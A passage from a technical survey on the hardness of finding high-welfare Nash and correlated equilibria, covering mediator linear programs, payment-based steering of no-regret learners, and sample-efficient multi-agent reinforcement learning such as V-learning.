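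In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) designed a more accurate side game and extended the result to every ε below 1/8. Their theorem concerns equilibria whose total welfare is less than 0.002 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 2, and this margin shrinks as ε approaches 1/8. They also proved that it takes quasi-polynomial time to decide whether a game has an ε-Nash equilibrium with total welfare below a given level, so a designer cannot quickly find out how bad the approximate equilibria of a large game can be.

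For very small ε, finding any approximate equilibrium may take just as long. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε it requires time $n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n}$, which nearly matches the running time of the search by Lipton and colleagues. The proof relies on a stronger assumption, that the standard path-following problem in PPAD takes exponential time. Rubinstein's ε is also orders of magnitude below 1/8, so for a wide range of ε, only the search for high welfare has a proven lower bound.

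| Tolerance ε | Finding any ε-Nash equilibrium | Finding one with near-best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Very small constant | Quasi-polynomial, by Rubinstein's assumption | Quasi-polynomial, by the same assumption |
| Up to 1/8 | Not covered by these results | Quasi-polynomial, by the exponential time hypothesis |
| 1/8 to 1/3 | Not covered by these results | At least as hard as planted clique |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Efficient | At least as hard as planted clique |
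| 1/2 and above | Efficient | Efficient |

All these lower bounds rest on unproven conjectures. Kothari and Mehta (2018), in *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash*, proved a bound like Rubinstein's without any conjecture, but only for a limited class of algorithms. These algorithms can get information about the game only from the solution to a simplified version of the equilibrium problem and from testing a list of candidate equilibria. The class includes the search by Lipton and colleagues.

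### Guaranteeing a share of the optimum

A designer may be content with much less than the best welfare. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński (2015), in *Approximate Nash Equilibria with Near Optimal Social Welfare*, asked what share of the optimum an ε-Nash equilibrium can guarantee. By the optimum they meant the highest total in the payoff table, whether or not it is an equilibrium. They proved that for every ε below 1/2, every two-agent game has an ε-Nash equilibrium with at least

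$$\left(1 - \sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

of the optimum.

In the proof, each agent independently plays its part of the optimal outcome with probability $p$ and its strategy from an exact Nash equilibrium otherwise. With probability $(1-p)^2$, both follow the equilibrium, where neither can gain by deviating. In all other cases, an agent could gain at most 1. The expected gain from deviating is therefore at most $1-(1-p)^2$, which equals ε when $p = 1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. Both agents play the optimal outcome with probability $p^2$, which gives the guaranteed share of the optimal welfare.

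At ε = 0.1, the guarantee is only 0.26% of the optimum, but many games allow far higher welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each agent can cooperate 41% of the time, because switching to always defecting would gain it only 0.1. Total welfare is then about 0.70, compared with 0.4 for mutual defection and 1.0 for mutual cooperation.

The mixture also gives an efficient algorithm if it starts from an approximate equilibrium that an efficient algorithm can find. With a starting tolerance of $\varepsilon^*$, the share becomes

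$$\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon^*}}\right)^2.$$

Starting from $\varepsilon^* = 0.3393$, this guarantees about 0.2% of the optimum at ε = 0.4 and 1.5% at ε = 0.49.

For ε ≥ 1/2, a different method guarantees a share of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon} - \varepsilon$, which is 91.4% at ε = 1/2. It starts from the optimal outcome, where at most one agent can gain more than 1/2 by deviating. If the row agent can gain that much, the column agent's payoff must be above 1/2, because otherwise the deviation would raise the total above the optimum. Since no payoff exceeds 1, the column agent can then gain less than 1/2. The same argument applies with the agents swapped. If one agent can gain more than ε, the algorithm mixes that agent's current action with its best response until its remaining gain is ε.

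No method can improve on this share in every game. Suppose the row agent has only one action and the column agent chooses between outcomes that pay (1, 0) and (0, 0.707). With a tolerance of 1/2, the column agent can choose the first outcome at most 70.7% of the time. Expected welfare is therefore at most $0.707 + 0.293 \times 0.707 = 0.914$, while the optimum is 1.

These guarantees are compatible with the lower bounds because they are much weaker. Deligkas and colleagues' theorem concerns a shortfall of less than 0.002, while Czumaj and colleagues' efficient algorithm for ε below 1/2 may lose more than 98% of the optimum. For small ε, Czumaj and colleagues prove that a suitable equilibrium exists but give no efficient way to find it. Austrin and colleagues showed that, when ε is small enough, finding an equilibrium that gives the agents 0.01 on average can be as hard as planted clique,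 even in a game with an equilibrium that gives them 0.99.

Games with very high optimal social welfare are easier. If the optimum is at least $(2-3\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, an efficient algorithm by Czumaj and colleagues finds an ε-Nash equilibrium with at least half the optimal welfare. At ε = 0.1, the optimum must be at least about 1.89 out of a possible 2, and the guarantee rises to about 95% of the optimum.

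### Worst cases and ordinary games

If the conjectures hold, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium with near-best welfare in every large game. The same limit applies to learning agents, because a computer could simulate them. If a simple learning rule always reached a near-best equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds, simulating it would be an efficient algorithm. Roughgarden warns that such results may not be good evidence about how real agents behave, because an efficient algorithm may look nothing like the way agents make decisions.

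Finding the best equilibrium can be easy in a particular game even though it is hard in the worst case. With two agents and ten actions each, there are only about a million pairs of action subsets, so a computer can check them all and find the best equilibrium exactly. Many larger games have a good pure equilibrium, which is easy to find by checking every cell of the payoff table.

Some of the hard games also depend on finely balanced payoffs. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, raising the payoff of the safe action from 1 to 1.01 destroys every good equilibrium, because an agent would then rather play safe than name a literal. Balcan and Braverman (2017), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*, studied games whose equilibria change little when payoffs change slightly, since the game being analysed often only approximates the one the agents play. The same is true when payoffs are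 estimated from samples. The planted clique results are harder to dismiss as artificial because the network is random, although the traps are still specially designed.

A game's structure can also make high-welfare equilibria easier to find. *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs via an Approximate Version of Carathéodory's Theorem* showed this in 2014 for games in which most outcomes have zero total welfare.

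The algorithm in *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs* adds a minimum total welfare to its constraints, then repeats the search with different minimums to find the highest one it can meet.

Good equilibria can be easier to find in games with many agents if each agent's payoff depends only on its neighbours in a network. When the network is a single line of agents, the algorithm in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* finds an exact Nash equilibrium whose total welfare is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. It runs in time polynomial in the number of agents, the largest payoff and $1/\varepsilon$. *Computing Constrained Approximate Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2017) gives a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for games in which each agent plays a separate two-agent game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. If the network is close enough to a tree, the algorithm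 finds approximate equilibria that meet extra conditions such as high welfare.

Experiments can make ordinary games look easier than they are. Fearnley, Igwe and Savani (2015), in *An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games*, found GAMUT, the standard library of test games, inadequate for testing approximation methods because many of its games have pure equilibria or other good approximate equilibria that are easy to find. An algorithm that does well on such games may do poorly when every good equilibrium requires the agents to randomise over many actions.

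## Coordinating agents through recommendations and payments

Finding the best equilibrium becomes much easier if a mediator can coordinate the agents' random choices, as in a correlated equilibrium. In a one-shot game between two agents, linear programming efficiently finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare. But somebody has to run the mediator, and the agents must trust it to draw its recommendations from the distribution it announced.

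### The best correlated equilibrium as a linear program

Let $x(a)$ be the probability that the mediator draws joint action $a$. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, write the problem in a form equivalent to

$$\max_x \sum_a x(a) \sum_i u_i(a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} x(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i, a_i, b,$$

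with all probabilities at least 0 and adding up to 1. Each constraint concerns an agent $i$ that hears the recommendation $a_i$ and considers playing $b$ instead. Everything is linear in $x$. In the Nash version, $x(a)$ would have to be a product of the agents' separate probabilities, which destroys the linearity. Utilitarian correlated-Q solves this program at every state.

In this version of chicken, each agent either yields or dares:

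| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one agent dares and the other yields, and welfare is 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, so expected welfare is about 9.33.

Suppose the mediator tells both agents to yield with probability $p$, and tells only one of them to dare with probability $q$ for each agent. It never recommends that both dare, since that outcome pays nothing. An agent that hears "yield" will obey if

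$$6p + 2q \ge 7p,$$

or $p \le 2q$. Since $p + 2q = 1$, the highest possible $p$ is 1/2. Welfare is $12p + 18q = 9 + 3p$, so the best correlated equilibrium has a welfare of 10.5. An agent told to yield infers that the other will also yield with probability 2/3, and expects 14/3 whether it obeys or dares. An agent told to dare knows that the other will yield, and gets 7.

The program also yields a dual value for each constraint, the rate at which welfare would rise if the constraint were slightly looser. In chicken, the dual value is 3/4 for the constraint on each agent's temptation to dare. If both agents tolerate a possible gain of $\delta$ from deviating, the best welfare is $10.5 + 1.5\delta$, up to the maximum of 12 at $\delta = 1$. A tolerance of 0.1 raises welfare by only 0.15.

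Coarse correlated equilibria add nothing in chicken, because an agent with two actions that commits to daring changes its behaviour only when it would have heard "yield". With more actions the difference can be very large. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, give this example, where $k$ is any number above 1:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
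|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $k$, 0 | $-k^2$, 0 | $-k^2$, 1 |
| **Bottom** | $-k^2$, 0 | 1, 0 | $-k^2$, −1 |

If the mediator recommends Top/Left or Bottom/Middle with equal probability, the column agent gets 0 on average. It would also average 0 by committing to Right in advance, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, with a welfare of $(k+1)/2$. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a column agent told to play Left knows that the row agent will play Top, and would rather play Right. The best correlated equilibrium is Bottom/Middle, with a welfare of 1. For $k = 99$, the coarse correlated equilibrium has fifty times the welfare, but it requires the column agent to commit to following the recommendation before seeing it.

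### Games with many agents

The linear program has one variable for each joint action, so with 30 agents and two actions each, it has more than a billion variables but only 60 incentive constraints. Many games this large have a short description. In a congestion game, for example, agents choose among resources such as roads, and the payoff from using a resource depends only on how many agents use it. The question is whether an algorithm can work from the short description without writing out the payoff table.

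Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008), gave efficient algorithms for finding a correlated equilibrium in a broad range of multi-player games. They also proved that finding the best one is NP-hard in several of these games, including congestion games and games in which payoffs depend on neighbours in a network, but easy in others, such as games where all agents are interchangeable.

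Jiang and Leyton-Brown explain the difference by adjusting the welfare of each joint action. They give each possible deviation a nonnegative weight, multiply it by what the deviating agent would lose, and add the results to the joint action's welfare. If the agent would gain, this lowers the total. The highest adjusted welfare of any joint action is an upper bound on the welfare of every correlated equilibrium, and with the right weights it equals the welfare of the best one. In chicken, a weight of 3/4 lowers the total for mutual yielding from 12 to 10.5 and raises the total for the two lopsided outcomes from 9 to 10.5. An algorithm that can quickly find the joint action with the highest adjusted welfare can therefore also find the best correlated equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown showed that this works when the agents form a tree and each plays a separate two-agent game with every neighbour.

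A designer might settle for a correlated equilibrium that is merely better than the worst one. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that even this is NP-hard in general for games with short descriptions. Their proof starts from a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any joint action reaches some target welfare. It then changes the payoffs and gives every agent an extra, safe action. With ten agents and a target of 10, the new payoffs could be:

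| What the agents do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Nobody plays safe | Everyone gets a tenth of the original total |
| One agent plays safe | 1 for that agent, 0 for the others |
| Several agents play safe | 0.1 for each of them, 0 for the others |

Everybody playing safe is an equilibrium with total welfare 1. No coarse correlated equilibrium has less, because each agent can guarantee itself 0.1. If some original joint action reaches the target, it gives each agent at least 1, and the best such joint action is an equilibrium with welfare of at least 10. If none does, every agent prefers playing safe to any mixture of the original joint actions, and no coarse correlated equilibrium has welfare above 1. Finding an equilibrium better than the worst would therefore reveal whether the target is reachable.

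The result also holds for approximate equilibria and for potential games. It limits learning as well as computation, as does the hardness of finding the best Nash equilibrium. Barman and Ligett found an exception in aggregative games, where an agent's payoff depends on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output in a market. In these games, an efficient algorithm finds an approximate correlated equilibrium with near-best welfare.

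### When the mediator speaks

In games with several moves, the mediator can announce a whole plan at the start or give each recommendation only when an agent needs it. A job-application game in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this choice affects welfare. An applicant is strong or weak with equal probability, and only the applicant knows which. The applicant sends one of two signals, which have no built-in meaning and don't directly affect the payoffs. The company sees the signal and decides whether to hire. Each payoff pair lists the applicant's payoff first, then the company's.

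| Applicant | Hire | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Weak** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Suppose the mediator tells the applicant in advance which signal to send in each case. A weak applicant then knows which signal a strong one would send and can copy it, so the signals carry no useful information. The company prefers rejecting everybody, for a payoff of 6, to hiring everybody, for an average payoff of 5. Total welfare is 6.

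Now suppose the mediator waits until the applicant knows its type. The mediator picks the strong applicant's signal at random, picks the weak applicant's signal separately, and tells the company to hire only if it sees the strong applicant's signal. A weak applicant can't tell which signal that is, so it has an even chance of being hired whichever one it sends. When the company hears "hire", the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, and the company's average payoff from hiring is 6.67. Everyone obeys, and total welfare is 10, the highest possible in this game.

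Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges defined this second kind of equilibrium in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2008). They showed that a short list of linear constraints describes all these equilibria in games with two agents who forget nothing and no chance moves, such as a deal of cards. With chance moves, no such short description exists unless P = NP.

Celli and colleagues studied a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each agent receives its whole plan at the start. It suits agents that cannot communicate during play. The table compares how hard it is to decide whether an equilibrium reaches a given welfare, using results that Cheval and colleagues proved or collected.

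| Equilibrium | Two agents, no chance moves | Many agents, with chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated, whole plan at the start | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Correlated, one recommendation at a time | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Coarse correlated, whole plan at the start | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Nash | NP-complete | ∃R-complete |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class ∃R, which includes deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, lies between NP and PSPACE. In one-shot games, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium, but in sequential games with many agents it is harder to find when the mediator announces whole plans. Cheval and colleagues also constructed small games in which every best correlated equilibrium of this kind mixes an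 exponential number of plans, so a mediator could not write one down in the usual form.

These games allow hidden information. Markov games with visible states raise separate questions, including whether agents can learn a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Correlation through repeated play

Agents can also reach correlated behaviour without a mediator. If two no-regret learners play for $T$ rounds, with mixed strategies $x^{(t)}$ and $y^{(t)}$ in round $t$, the average distribution of their joint actions is

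$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x^{(t)} \otimes y^{(t)},$$

where $\otimes$ means that the agents randomise independently within the round. This average is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In chicken, the agents could reproduce the mediator's best distribution over four rounds. In three of them the row agent yields while the column agent yields with probability 2/3, and in the fourth the row agent dares while the column agent yields.

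Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, asked how many rounds no-regret learners need if the equilibrium must also have near-optimal welfare. They call a mixture of $T$ independent profiles, with possibly unequal weights, $T$-sparse. A 1-sparse coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If each agent has $n$ actions, $T = n$ is enough to represent any distribution, because each of the row agent's actions can have its own profile.

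The two theorems cover different levels of precision. The precision in the table bounds both how much an agent can gain by deviating and how far welfare can fall below that of the best $T$-sparse equilibrium. The exponent $c$ is a constant, and $\delta$ can be any positive constant.

| Number of profiles $T$ | Precision | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $n^{1-\delta}$ | $n^{-c}$ | NP-hard |
| Up to a fixed power of $\log n$ | $(\log n)^{-c}$ | Time $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$, by the planted clique conjecture |
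| A constant | A constant that depends on $T$ | The same |
| $n$ | Exact | Efficient, by linear programming |

The first row gives the paper's first theorem, and the next two rows give the second. The proof of the first theorem extends Gilboa and Zemel's clique game. If a network contains a clique of $k$ points, the agents can divide it into $T$ groups and both pick from the same group in each round. They then match with probability $T/k$ instead of $1/k$, which raises welfare because matching gives slightly higher payoffs. An algorithm can use a near-best $T$-sparse equilibrium to recover a clique at least $1/(2T)$ times as large as the largest one. Finding even this rough approximation is NP-hard when $T$ is $n^{1-\delta}$.

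At high precision, learners with realistic computing power therefore need roughly $n$ rounds in the worst case, enough to try every action, even if they know the whole game and coordinate fully. By contrast, a standard no-regret method called multiplicative weights reaches some coarse correlated equilibrium with tolerance $\varepsilon$ in about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. At a fixed tolerance such as 0.01, the theorems cover only a constant number of rounds, so it remains open whether learners could get within 0.01 of the best welfare in a number of rounds that grows slowly with $n$.

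A mediator avoids this limit because a single draw from its distribution can already be correlated.

### A zero-sum game between a mediator and a deviator

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, found a way to apply learning methods to the mediator's problem. They turn it into a zero-sum game between the mediator, who chooses how to recommend actions, and a deviator, who looks for profitable ways to disobey. If $\mu$ is the mediator's strategy, the mediator's payoff is

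$$W(\mu) - \lambda \sum_i \text{(agent } i\text{'s gain from the deviation)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of gain. The deviator tries to make this payoff as low as possible. Methods for zero-sum games, which have no equilibrium selection problem, can then find the best equilibrium of a game that does.

The penalty must be large enough. In chicken, if the mediator tells both agents to yield with probability $p$ above 1/2, each agent can gain $2p - 1$ by daring when told to yield. The mediator's payoff is then

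$$9 + 3p - 2\lambda(2p-1).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mediator does best at $p = 1$, where it incurs a penalty of 1 and gets 11, but the agents wouldn't obey that recommendation. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 3/4, the dual value from the linear program, the mediator's best choice is the true optimum, $p = 1/2$.

In large games the necessary penalty may be very high, and the resulting range of rewards makes deep reinforcement learning harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a second method, which tests whether any equilibrium reaches a target welfare $\tau$ by solving a game between the mediator and a deviator. The deviator can either exploit a profitable deviation or collect the amount by which welfare falls short of $\tau$. The algorithm raises $\tau$ if the mediator can avoid losing and lowers it otherwise. With rewards between 0 and 1, solving seven games locates the optimum to within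 0.01. If the solver for each game has precision ε, the result is an ε-approximate equilibrium with welfare at most 2ε below the best.

With the penalty method, the mediator's average strategy approaches the set of best equilibria at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ rounds of learning, and a variant guarantees that its latest strategy does so at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$. In sequential games, a single round can still take exponential time for correlated equilibria. Each round can be computed efficiently for communication equilibria, in which agents also report what they know to the mediator, which remembers their reports.

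Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty method on 23 versions of standard games, aiming for an error within 1% of the payoff range, and compared it with linear programming. In a bridge endgame with about 911,000 positions, learning took 13 seconds to find the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium, while linear programming had not finished after an hour. The learning times are the best over several settings, which makes the comparison somewhat favorable to learning, but many of the gaps are more than tenfold. Both methods ran out of time on some games.

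They also used the target method with deep reinforcement learning to design a four-round auction, with the seller's revenue rather than welfare as the objective. The auction earned about 1.1, while the second-price auctions they compared it with earned at most 1. Because the best responses came from neural networks, the experiment does not prove that bidders had no better strategy.

This approach assumes a mediator that can commit to a strategy and has a model or simulator of the game. It requires no payments, but it assumes that agents will follow recommendations when they cannot gain by disobeying.

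### Steering learners with small payments

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that pays learning agents to move to a better equilibrium. The agents need only have low regret when payments count as part of their reward.

In a one-shot game with a pure target equilibrium, the mediator pays an agent a small bonus $\alpha$ whenever it plays its part. If any other agent fails to do so, it adds 1, the highest payoff in the game. In the stag hunt with payoffs divided by four, the incentives become:

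| Partner's action | Payoff from Stag | Payment for Stag | Total from Stag | Payoff from Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | $\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$ | 0.75 |
| Hare | 0 | $1+\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$ | 0.75 |

Stag is now better whatever the partner does, so low-regret agents must play it in nearly every round. The mediator owes the large payment only when an agent hunts stag and its partner does not, so once both agents hunt stag it pays only $\alpha$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the mediator can choose $\alpha$ so that both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

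Total payments can still be large. For two agents whose regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the theorem limits the average payment to each agent to about 0.057 after 100 million rounds, which allows a total of 5.7 million times the highest payoff in the game. Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed budget is enough in general, using agents that return to the worse of two equilibria whenever the current payments allow it. The mediator must pay at least a certain amount in each round to prevent this, so it eventually runs out of money. Many learners would probably stay at the better equilibrium once they reached it, but low regret alone does not guarantee that.

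The payments can fade only if the target is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from the first section, so a mediator would have to keep paying each agent at least 0.3 per round to sustain it.

Sequential games are harder to steer if the mediator sees only the moves agents make, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. An insurance payment may then fall due at a point that play rarely reaches, so it must be very large to affect the agent's choice. For any fixed cap on payments, Zhang and colleagues constructed a game in which steering fails. Steering works if the cap can grow like $T^{1/8}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, but their bound on the average payment shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds.

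Payments alone cannot steer agents to every mixed equilibrium. If the mediator also gives recommendations, following them becomes a pure strategy, and the same method works for mixed and correlated equilibria. In chicken, the mediator could guide agents to the distribution with a welfare of 10.5. If it sees the agents' full strategies, it can search for the best equilibrium while it steers, with payments and welfare loss shrinking like $T^{-1/6}$. Whether or not it searches, it must know the game and a bound on the agents' regret.

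### Phi-Actor-Critic

*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to try to select good correlated equilibria without paying the agents. The agents train together but act separately. During training, a central critic network estimates each agent's return and how much the agent would have gained from each alternative action. These estimated gains are the agent's swap regrets. If they stay low on average in a repeated game, play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

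Each agent's policy gives higher probability to actions that the agent has regretted not taking. Training maximises the sum of the estimated returns, with a penalty for each agent intended to keep its regret below 0.15. An agent's penalty rises when its regret exceeds this limit, much like the prices in the linear program. Training starts without the penalty to give the agents time to explore, since the critic cannot evaluate actions that no agent has tried.

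Lee and colleagues first tested the method on repeated versions of the stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, it reached Stag/Stag, while the other methods tended towards Hare/Hare. Both it and QMIX, which has no regret constraint, reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector in that game gains 2 in the current round, so cooperation can be a correlated equilibrium only if players punish defection in later rounds.

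Results on the larger tests are mixed. In Harvest, agents gather apples that regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0 meaning equal shares.

| Method | Total reward in Harvest | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.3 | 0.26 |
| MAPPO | 116.6 | 0.18 |
| QMIX | 94.5 | 0.40 |

Phi-Actor-Critic earned a total reward 15% higher than MAPPO, a standard policy-gradient method, but distributed it less equally among agents. In a cooperative task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, it had the highest reward of five methods, though two of the others had lower regret. In a chasing game with conflicting goals, MAPPO's mean reward was far higher (227.7, against 12.6 for Phi-Actor-Critic), but Lee and colleagues favour their own result because its regret was lower and more evenly shared.

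They also tested the method on the chasing game with parts removed. Without the bias towards regretted actions, average regret rose from 482 to 1,933 and varied widely between runs. Without the regret constraint, which is supposed to select the equilibrium, regret rose only to 510 and reward fell from 12.6 to 10.9. The change in reward is well within the variation between the five runs, so this experiment is weak evidence that the constraint improves welfare.

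Lee and colleagues sketch a proof that play approaches an approximate correlated equilibrium if the critic's errors are small everywhere. The proof applies to repeated one-shot games and doesn't guarantee anything about welfare. Its extension to Markov games covers only deviations that change one action at a time. In Harvest, they measured the distance from equilibrium with the critic's own regret estimates, so an error in the critic could hide a profitable deviation. The method needs no payments and no mediator once training ends, but the designer must control the training of every agent, and it works only with discrete actions.

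## Which equilibria can be learned from samples

Linear programs and mediators can be used only when the game is known. Agents that know neither the rewards nor the transitions of a Markov game must discover them by playing, and every episode takes time. Since about 2020, theorists have worked out how many episodes agents need to learn different kinds of equilibrium. They have also shown that some kinds are PPAD-hard to compute even when the rules are known.

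The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which requires the algorithm to output an ε-equilibrium with high probability after a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and with $1/\varepsilon$. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, use a standard version of the PAC model. The agents know the number of states, the discount factor and their own actions. They can learn anything else only by choosing a joint policy, playing an episode and recording what happens. If the game never ends, they stop each episode after about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 steps.

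In this model, agents cannot learn a perfect equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating, whatever state play starts from. If play never reaches some state, the agents cannot learn what happens there, however many episodes they play.

### Self-play in zero-sum games

In self-play, the same algorithm trains all the agents. Yu Bai and Chi Jin gave PAC guarantees for it in 2020, for games between two agents with opposite rewards. Their method keeps an upper and a lower estimate of agent 1's return from each joint action. Working backwards from the last step, the upper estimate is

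$$\overline{Q}_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \overline{V}_{h+1}(s') + \beta_h(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are averages from past play. The bonus $\beta$ shrinks roughly like $H/\sqrt{n}$ once the agents have tried the joint action $n$ times in that state. The lower estimate subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. Agent 1 acts on the upper estimates and agent 2 on the lower ones, so each is optimistic about joint actions they have rarely tried and explores them. The difference between the two estimates at the start limits how much the agents could gain by deviating, and training can stop when it falls below ε.

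Bai and Jin's method had to find a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game at each state, which isn't zero-sum because the agents act on different estimates. In the same year, Qiaomin Xie and colleagues avoided this difficulty by computing a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) instead. This works because the agents' marginal strategies in a CCE of a zero-sum game form a Nash equilibrium.

A refined version from 2021, Nash value iteration, needs about $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions. Every algorithm needs at least about $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. If each player has five actions, the bounds differ by a factor of 2.5.

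Learning from recordings of other agents' play is less reliable. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. Agent 2 chooses between a harmless state and one where the agents play matching pennies, a guessing game in which both must randomise. At equilibrium, agent 2 always chooses the harmless state, so the recordings contain no matching pennies and agent 1 can't learn how to play it. A new opponent can then choose matching pennies and exploit agent 1, although that choice would be a mistake against a competent player. If the learner can ask an expert what to do in the states it visits, the number of questions it needs grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Equilibria that depend on threats are hard to learn from recordings for the same reason, because recordings of agents that comply never show the punishment.

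### The number of joint actions

Nash value iteration extends to any number of agents with different rewards. The algorithm keeps upper value estimates for each agent and computes an equilibrium of the one-shot game they define at every state and step. Finding a Nash equilibrium of this game is PPAD-hard in general, but a linear program can find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

The number of episodes remains a problem because the algorithm must estimate the outcome of every joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions. With 100 states and 10 steps, there are nearly 10 billion combinations of state, step and joint action. The algorithm tries ten of them per episode, so trying each one once takes almost a billion episodes.

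### V-learning

In V-learning, which Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Tiancheng Yu introduced in 2021, an agent never estimates the value of a joint action. It keeps one value estimate $V_h(s)$ for each state and step, along with a probability distribution over its own actions. In the example above, an agent needs 5,000 action probabilities instead of 10 billion estimates. On the $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$, each agent does the following:

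1. It draws an action from its current distribution for that state and step, then observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It updates its estimate,

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\,\big[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\,\big], \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

where $\beta_t$ is again a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits.

3. It treats $r + V_{h+1}(s')$ as the payoff of the action it took and updates the distribution with a bandit algorithm, which has low regret even though it sees only the payoffs of chosen actions.

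The bandit algorithm must work even when payoffs change arbitrarily. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact only while their policies are fixed, which they are not during learning.

The step size $\alpha_t$ gives recent visits more weight. With $H = 4$, after three visits the latest counts for 71% of the estimate, the second for 24% and the first for 5%. Early visits get less weight because their updates used poor estimates of what would happen at the next step.

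To play the policy that V-learning outputs, the agents first draw a shared random episode number $k$. They then draw one of the visits that training made to the current state and step before episode $k$, using the weights above. Each agent samples an action from the distribution it had at that visit. The episode of that visit becomes the new $k$, and the agents repeat the procedure at the next step. This nested replay is necessary because $V_h(s)$ averages over visits whose later steps relied on different policies. Averaging the distributions at each state would give a joint policy to which these estimates don't apply.

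The result is an approximate CCE that depends on the time step and, through $k$, on the history. A version by Ziang Song, Song Mei and Yu Bai requires about $H^5 S A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. With 100 states, 10 steps, five actions and rewards between 0 and 1, learning to a tolerance of 1 takes on the order of 50 million episodes, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Adding more agents hardly changes this number.

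Daskalakis and colleagues designed SPoCMAR, an algorithm that learns policies that depend only on the current state and time step. The number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of agents, even though the number of joint actions grows exponentially. The agents can run it separately, but they need shared random numbers both to learn the policies and to play them.

### Stationary equilibria

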